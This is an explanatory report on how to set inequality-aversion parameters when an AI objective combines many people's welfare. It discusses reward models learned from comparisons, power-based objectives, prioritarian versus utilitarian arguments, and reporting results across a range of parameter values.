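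Hammitt cites several studies in which money adds less to people's wellbeing when they are in poor health, because illness limits what they can enjoy. This assumes that insurance or someone else pays for their care. Large medical bills make money add more. A γ of 0.48 gives a point of welfare 1.4 times as much weight for the ill person as for the healthy one. If a pound does the ill person 20 per cent less good, its social value is still about 1.1 times that of a pound for the healthy person. If it does 40 per cent less good, the ratio falls to about 0.8. A utilitarian would give the pound to the healthy person in both cases. Because the two people have the same income, changing ε can't reproduce any of these judgements.

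Work raises the same difficulty. Someone who earns £30,000 a year working 30 hours a week has a different life from someone who works 60 hours a week for the same income. Layard and Oparina object that incomes can't reflect how being "sick or sacked" affects a person. The Green Book reports that unemployed people are less happy than people in work, even after accounting for their lower incomes. An income-based analysis would therefore miss part of the harm of unemployment even if benefits fully replaced the lost wage.

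Environmental goods can matter as much. Adler and Treich describe a 2008 study by Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson, who added environmental quality to the utility function in DICE, a widely used economic model of climate change. The best path for emissions depended heavily on how easily extra consumption can make up for a worse environment, which ε does not measure.

When the benefit is a longer life, even the direction of an income-based weight can be wrong. Any positive ε gives more weight to a pound that goes to a poorer person. Hammitt cites 2021 work by Adler and others in which wellbeing depends on a person's lifespan and average income. In that work, utilitarian weights rise with income, because a year of life contains more welfare for someone with more to spend. Prioritarian weights can rise or fall with income, because a richer person gains more from each year but prioritarians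 give less weight to gains for people who are better off.

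## Setting the parameter in an AI objective

An AI system that serves many people needs a rule for combining their interests, which usually means choosing a value of γ. A designer can reach a defensible value in five steps.

1. Name the quantity that the objective adds up, and say whose it is.
2. Find out whether diminishing returns are already inside it.
3. Find out what fixes its zero and its unit, and whether one person's number is comparable with another's.
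4. Choose a function whose rankings don't depend on anything the scale leaves arbitrary.
5. Run a range of values of γ that includes zero, and report which decisions change.

### What the objective adds up

The quantity determines which parameter the designer needs.

| Quantity | Are diminishing returns already inside? | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No | ε |
| Reported wellbeing | Yes | γ |
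| A score learned from people's choices | As far as their choices reflect them | γ, if the scale supports it |
| A long-run return (the total of all future rewards) | Only if the designer built them into the reward | ε or γ, depending on the reward |
| Power, such as the number of goals a person can reach | Depends on how resources turn into goals | Neither, without a further argument |

A simple test for diminishing returns is to give a simulated person more of a resource and measure how much the score rises. If going from 10 units to 20 raises the score as much as going from 20 to 40, the score contains a logarithm and ρ is 1. A delivery service's reward of 1 per parcel has no diminishing returns, because a household's tenth parcel adds as much as its first.

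The numbers that an AI objective combines may not belong to people. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, divide a system's reward into parts that can stand for stakeholders, user groups or types of resource. In *Balancing Act* (2024), the parts are the clauses of an instruction, and one version of the objective keeps the system from favouring one clause over another. Surveys about people's lives are not evidence about how to balance clauses or types of resource.

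Even objectives that look value-free add up outcomes across people. Most classifiers learn by maximising the share of correct predictions. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, interpret this as a social welfare function that gives each person 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and weights everyone equally. In their example, a school trains a model to predict whether extra help would enable a student to pass a final exam. Choosing students this way maximises the number of passes, but ignores who gets the help and how much each student would benefit from passing.

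### Scores learned from comparisons

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer x to answer x′ is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(x′)))),

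where r is the score. Only the difference between the two scores appears in the formula. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the differences, and therefore all the predictions, as they were. No amount of comparison data can reveal the right constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt and from person to person.

Adding a constant to the scores doesn't affect ordinary training, because it raises the expected score of every possible model by the same amount. The constant does matter once a designer applies a power function to the scores. Suppose a system must give the same answer to two users, Maya and Leo, whose scores are as follows.

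| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1 | 3 |
| Leo | 6 | 3 |

At γ = 1 the objective adds up the logarithms of the scores, so it ranks answers by the product of the scores. B wins by 9 to 6. If the reward model had learned scores 10 points higher, A would win by 176 to 169. Both sets of scores imply an 88 per cent probability that Maya prefers B and a 95 per cent probability that Leo prefers A. If the scores were 2 points lower, Maya's score for A would be negative and have no logarithm. A γ of 1 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular degree of concern for Maya until something other than the comparisons fixes the zero point of the scores.

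An early system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), combined these two ingredients. The researchers asked small groups of British participants for their opinions on political questions, and trained a language model to write statements the whole group might endorse. Participants rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7. The researchers turned each person's ratings into pairwise comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and combined its scores with Atkinson's function. They assumed "for simplicity" that the scores were cardinal and comparable between people. The original ratings at least used the same labelled points for everyone, but converting them into comparisons discarded that information. Predicting the ratings directly would have been a better basis for a power function.

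Another way to fix the zero is to add an option that every user values at zero, such as receiving no answer. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) makes this assumption. It determines the constant only by assuming that all users are equally well off without an answer. Any answer worse than none also still has a negative score.

The unit is also a problem, because in the Bradley–Terry model it depends on how consistently people choose. A user who picks B 98 per cent of the time has a gap of 3.9 between the two answers, compared with Maya's 2. This user may care more than Maya, or may know more about the subject or answer more carefully. Even a plain sum of scores therefore assumes that consistent people have more at stake.

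### Functions that fit the scale

The table shows what happens to a ranking when the scores change in ways that the data may be unable to detect.

| Function | Same constant added for everyone | Different constants for different people | Everyone's scores multiplied by the same number | Different multiples for different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (γ = 0) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
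| Product (γ = 1) | Can change | Can change | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Other power functions | Can change | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
| Exponential (Kolm–Pollak) | Unchanged | Can change | Unchanged if β is divided by that number | Can change |
| Lowest score only, or weights by rank | Unchanged | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |

Wienand and colleagues prove that, for this family of objectives, any change in the unit of welfare requires this adjustment to β.

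The exponential function is the natural replacement for a power function when the zero is unknown but common to everyone. Fitting a separate reward model to each person doesn't guarantee a common zero. For Maya and Leo, maximizing the exponential function at β = 1 selects answer B, even if a designer adds the same constant to both people's scores. Adding 5 to Maya's scores alone changes the selection to A. Maximizing the sum selects A in every case.

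*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the zero point of each group's reward scale determines whether a compromise wins. Half of a population gives alternatives A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. The three totals are equal, so maximizing the sum leaves a tie. Maximizing the product or the lowest reward selects B, which gives everyone ½. But if the second group's rewards were all 1 point higher, both of these rules would select A, the first group's favourite, although neither group's comparisons between the alternatives would have changed. The compromise depends on giving each group's least favourite alternative a reward of zero. That convention may be sensible, but it is a further moral assumption, because it treats the two groups as equally badly off when they get their last choice.

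Many machine-learning systems minimise a loss, such as an error rate, so they have no welfare score. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, argues that there is no neutral way to turn a loss into a utility. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 0 and 40 per cent for two groups, and another has 25 per cent for both. Adding the squared error rates favours the second classifier (0.125 against 0.16), while multiplying the groups' accuracy rates favours the first (0.60 against 0.56), although both methods are averse to inequality and use the same facts. Some losses also have no upper limit, so a designer can't subtract them from a maximum to get a positive score. Cousins therefore applies the axioms directly to harm and calls the result malfare.

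### An objective that adds up human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI agent that tries to increase people's power, roughly the number of goals each person could reach, without trying to learn what they currently want. For each person, the agent estimates the probability of reaching every possible goal, applies an exponent greater than 1 to each probability, and adds up the results. The total, X, is an effective count of attainable goals. With squared probabilities, as in the paper's simulation, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has an X of 1, because squaring penalises unreliability.

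Power is then w = log₂ X, measured in bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of goals. To discourage the agent from concentrating power in a few people, the objective adds up −2^(−ξw) across the population, where ξ (xi) is a positive number. Since 2^w is X,

−2^(−ξw) = −X^(−ξ).

Differentiating with respect to X shows that one more goal is worth ξ / X^(1 + ξ). This value falls by 1 + ξ per cent for each one per cent rise in the number of goals, so the objective has a constant relative aversion of 1 + ξ over goals. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1, which gives a relative aversion of 2.

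The formula ε = ρ + kγ gives the same answer if goals replace income and bits replace utility. The logarithm makes ρ equal to 1. The elasticity k is 1/ln X and the aversion over bits, γ, is ξ ln X, so kγ = ξ and ε = 1 + ξ.

A single objective therefore has several inequality-aversion parameters, depending on the unit.

| Unit | Aversion to inequality when ξ = 1 |
|---|---|
| Goals | Relative aversion of 2 at every level |
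| Bits | Relative aversion of 0.7 at one bit and 6.9 at ten bits |
| Money, if goals are proportional to money | Relative aversion of 2 at every level |
| Money, if every £10,000 buys one bit | Relative aversion of 0.7 at £10,000 and 2.8 at £40,000 |

The last row assumes that money buys bits at a constant rate, which Heitzig and Potham consider plausible when people can pay others to make independent choices for them. Someone who took an ε of 1.5 from an income survey would have to decide which of these rows it referred to. Treating it as the aversion over goals gives a ξ of 0.5, while treating it as ξ itself gives an aversion over goals of 2.5.

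The paper cites the leaky-bucket study by Amiel and colleagues, but only for the mathematical forms. The values in that literature, 0.2 to 0.3, wouldn't fit the objective, which requires ξ to be positive. An aversion over goals of 0.25, for example, would require a ξ of −0.75.

The choice of ξ = 1 comes from a moral argument about a person's last binary choice. Reducing someone from two goals to one lowers their contribution to the total, −X^(−1), from −½ to −1, a loss of ½. Another person who already has two goals also contributes −½, and even unlimited power could only raise this towards zero, a gain of less than ½. No gain to that person can therefore make up for the loss, whereas a large enough gain could at any ξ below 1. The same reasoning applies to Fleurbaey and Zambrano's question about protected income, where an ε of 2 protects half of what Ana has.

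It also has the same weakness when several people gain. If two other people each go from two goals to four, their gains of ¼ each offset the loss of someone's last choice. To rule this out when n other people each have two goals, 2^ξ must be at least n + 1. For a million people, ξ would have to be about 20, and the agent would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful. A designer who wants to protect everyone's last choice should add that protection as a separate constraint and choose ξ on other grounds.

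Heitzig and Potham's simulation can't help with choosing the parameter, because it included only one human and so involved no distribution of power between people. In a small grid world, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way in all five training runs. Heitzig and Potham call for further research on the effects of the parameters.

### The case for zero and the prioritarian reply

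Aouad and colleagues take the average of all users' utilities as their target, which means a γ of zero. They justify it with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, that society's preferences do too and treat everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities. In a footnote, Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their utilities describe fixed outcomes, whereas the theorem is about gambles. Choices between two answers don't show how a user would feel about a gamble between them, so the theorem supports the target only by analogy.

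A prioritarian can reply that the utilities in the theorem represent preferences between gambles, and that their sum is a sum of welfare only if the Bernoulli axiom (neutrality towards risks to one's own welfare) holds. Prioritarians who accept the axiom, such as Adler, have to reject one of the theorem's premises instead.

Suppose two people can each have a welfare of 24 for certain, or they can toss a coin that leaves one of them at 10 and the other at 40. Each has an expected welfare of 25 from the toss, so both prefer it. A prioritarian with a γ of 1 would choose 24 for both, because they count 10 and 40 as only as good as 20 each. The utilitarian objects that this overrides a unanimous preference. The prioritarian answers that one person is certain to end up at 10, and that this person still has a claim even though nobody yet knows who it is. People who find the utilitarian's objection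 decisive should set γ to zero.

Designers of reinforcement-learning systems face a similar dispute over whether to average over chance before or after applying the welfare function. Siddique and colleagues use Gini-type weights, which depend on rank. For example, the weights might be ⅔ for the lower of two users' returns and ⅓ for the higher. One policy gives both users 4 every time, and another gives 10 to a randomly chosen user and nothing to the other. If the system averages first, each user expects 5 from the random policy, so it scores 5 and the equal policy scores 4. If the system applies the weights to each outcome first, the random policy scores 3.3 and the equal policy still scores 4. Siddique and colleagues argue that only averaging first ensures fair treatment. That is reasonable for a service that the same people use thousands of times, because their luck evens out, but it is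 less convincing for a single decision about who gets a transplant.

There is also a practical argument for setting the parameter to zero, which makes the objective a sum. The sum is the only function in the table above that doesn't need a common zero point, so it may be the only one that comparison data can support. But a designer who chooses the sum for that reason should say so. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that equal weights also express a view about how to distribute value.

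Pooling everyone's comparisons in one reward model doesn't give the utilitarian answer either. Adapting an example from Aouad and colleagues, suppose that seven out of ten users each gain 1 from an answer, compared with receiving none, and the other three each lose 3. The total is −2, so a utilitarian would withhold the answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, users choose it 53 per cent of the time on average, so the pooled reward model gives it a positive score. The three users' strong dislike has little effect because their probability of choosing the answer can't fall below zero. Pooling doesn't prioritise the worse off, since it discounts strong preferences however well a person's life is going.

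The sign estimator replaces the usual training loss with one that only counts whether the model predicts the right winner. It recovers the correct ranking if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In tests on simulated users, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. In the ten-user example, where the spread is lopsided, it would make the same mistake as the pooled model, because the answer still wins most comparisons. It also produces only a population average, and applying a function to that average cannot give priority to anyone. A designer who wants to test values of γ above zero has to keep each person's or group's scores separate until the last step, as Zhong and colleagues do.

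### Where published objectives got their parameters

In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) judge a predictive model from the position of someone who will be one of the people it makes predictions about, but doesn't know which. They assign each person a benefit b, which is higher when the prediction is more favourable than the person deserves, and average b^α over everyone. In one comparison of models they set α to 0.8, which corresponds to an Atkinson parameter of 0.2. They describe the curvature as risk aversion, so in this report's terms the 0.2 is a value of ρ, and their objective is utilitarian.

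That comparison used COMPAS data, which come from a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The benefit was 0 for a wrongful unfavourable prediction, 1 for a correct prediction and 1.5 for an undeserved favourable one. At α = 0.8, 2.6 undeserved favourable predictions offset one wrongful unfavourable one, compared with 2 without curvature. Raising the benefit of an undeserved favourable prediction from 1.5 to 2 would lower the 2.6 to 1.3, so the benefit numbers matter more here than the parameter does. Heidari and colleagues offer no evidence for 0.8, and they concentrate on values between 0 and 1. They cite the lottery experiments of Carlsson and colleagues, but the risk aversion of 2 to 3 found there would make α negative.

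The table compares the reasons behind the parameters.

| Work | What it adds up | Parameter | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidari and colleagues | Benefit from a prediction | 0.2 in one comparison | Axioms for the power function, none for the value |
| Cousins | Expected loss of each group | Left to the user | Axioms for the family of functions |
| Bakker and colleagues | Predicted agreement | 0 in the main results | Axioms for the family, ease of interpretation for the value |
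| *Balancing Act* | Fit with each clause of an instruction | 0, 1 and infinity | Popularity of the three rules |
| Zhong and colleagues | Learned rewards of each party | 0, 1 and infinity | Presented as an open moral choice |
| Heitzig and Potham | Power | ξ = 1 | Argument about a person's last binary choice |
| Aouad and colleagues | Users' utilities | 0 | Harsanyi's axioms |
| Siddique and colleagues | Return on each objective | Weights that fall with rank | Axioms for the form, which leave the size of the weights open |

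None of these works took its value from a study of attitudes to income or a survey about welfare. They therefore haven't made the mistake of copying an ε into a welfare objective, but future designers could. Axioms narrow the choice to a family of functions, but only Harsanyi's pick a member of it, so designers usually choose one for convenience.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a difference in habits that may explain this. Economists put most of their effort into estimating people's objectives, while engineers typically take the objective as given and ask how to achieve it.

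### Should γ depend on how well off everyone is?

All the functions so far have a fixed inequality-aversion parameter. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, let it depend on society's overall welfare. Their main example is triage. In normal times hospitals often treat the sickest patients first, but in a disaster many guidelines call for saving as many lives as possible.

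In the simplest version of their model, social welfare v is a mixture of average and lowest utility, and the weight on the lowest is v itself:

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest.

The definition is circular, but it has exactly one solution, v = average / (1 + average − lowest). The circularity prevents a contradiction that a simpler rule can produce. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator, which doubles a patient's chance of survival, and two patients whose chances without it are 0.3 and 0.5. The simpler rule might be to maximise the average when welfare is below 0.6 and the lowest chance otherwise. Maximising the average gives the ventilator to the stronger patient and produces a welfare of 0.65, so the rule requires maximising the lowest chance instead. That gives the ventilator to the weaker patient and produces a welfare of 0.5, so the rule requires maximising the average again.

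With the circular definition, the hospital can compare the two options directly. The table also shows a crisis in which every survival chance is half as high.

| | Ventilator to the stronger patient | Ventilator to the weaker patient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times: survival chances | 0.3 and 1.0 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Normal times: v | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Crisis: survival chances | 0.15 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.25 |
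| Crisis: v | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The weaker patient gets the ventilator in normal times and the stronger patient gets it in the crisis. No constant γ could produce this switch, because halving all the numbers does not change how a power function ranks two options.

However, real triage may not require a changing γ. Practice may change in a disaster because the options change, even if values stay the same. Echenique and colleagues first consider a crisis with too few ventilators for all the vulnerable patients. Some of them will go untreated under any policy, so the lowest survival chance can't rise, but treating stronger patients raises the average. They then consider a hospital with almost enough ventilators for everyone, where treating the vulnerable first raises the lowest chance and barely reduces the average. A planner who always put half the weight on the average and half on the lowest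 chance would favor stronger patients in the first case and vulnerable patients in the second.

Echenique and colleagues also describe policies that move the other way. During the pandemic, federal aid for American schools came with a rule against cutting spending per pupil faster in high-poverty schools than in the rest of their district. For incomes, they suggest that two people on $50,000 each may be better than one on $95,000 and one on $25,000, yet when all the incomes double, the unequal pair may be better. No constant ε allows both judgements. But a utilitarian could make both by believing that the value of an extra dollar falls quickly just above the poverty line and more slowly after that. The example is evidence that ε varies with income, but it doesn't show whether γ varies with welfare.

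They also cite Costa-Font and Cowell's finding that aversion to inequality falls with income. That finding comes from comparing richer and poorer individuals, so it doesn't show what either group would want for a richer or poorer society.

A designer may build in one of these patterns without noticing. The exponential function's relative aversion rises with welfare, so it penalizes a given proportional inequality less when everyone is badly off. If a power function has its zero at 2 on a satisfaction scale, its aversion relative to the reported score falls as the score rises, from 2γ at a score of 4 to 1.3γ at 8.

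A constant γ seems the better default. Under a rule that depends on total welfare, the system's choice between two patients can change because people unaffected by the decision have become better off. Designers who want emergency rules can write them separately, along with the conditions that trigger them, which also makes the rules easier for others to check and challenge.

### Reporting a range

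Suppose a system must choose between three policies for two equally large groups, and has a wellbeing score from 0 to 10 for each group under each policy. If its objective applies a power function to these scores and treats the bottom of the scale as zero wellbeing, the best policy depends on γ as follows.

| Policy | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Total | Best when γ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
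| P | 4 | 9 | 13 | Below 0.67 |
| Q | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | Between 0.67 and 2 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 12 | Above 2 |

These thresholds are more useful than a single recommendation. The system would choose P using the British ratings survey's value of 0.48, but Q using 0.7, the top of the range for respondents who understood the task. The people responsible for the system can see that the choice between P and Q is a real moral one, and that R requires a stronger aversion than the ratings support. If the designer had inserted an ε of 1.5 from an income study, the system would have chosen Q, and nobody would have known that the choice was close.

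The range should also cover different zeros, with γ re-estimated from the survey answers for each one. Moving the zero to 2 while keeping γ at 0.5 changes the best policy from P to Q. But with the zero at 2, the same answers imply a γ of only 0.27, which makes P best again. A designer who varies the zero and γ independently will report disagreements about the best policy that the evidence doesn't support.

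If the scores come only from pairwise comparisons, the range should also include several constants for each person. If the recommendation changes with those constants, it depends on the designer's convention, and more comparisons of the same kind won't determine which constants to use.

Sometimes the parameter's value makes no detectable difference. Bakker and colleagues drew values of Atkinson's parameter at random during training so that their system could work with different welfare functions. When they compared the functions in a separate experiment, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement rating, possibly because the statement with the highest average appeal was often also the one that dissenters disliked least. In such cases, the designer can use the simple sum and publish the comparison to justify that choice.
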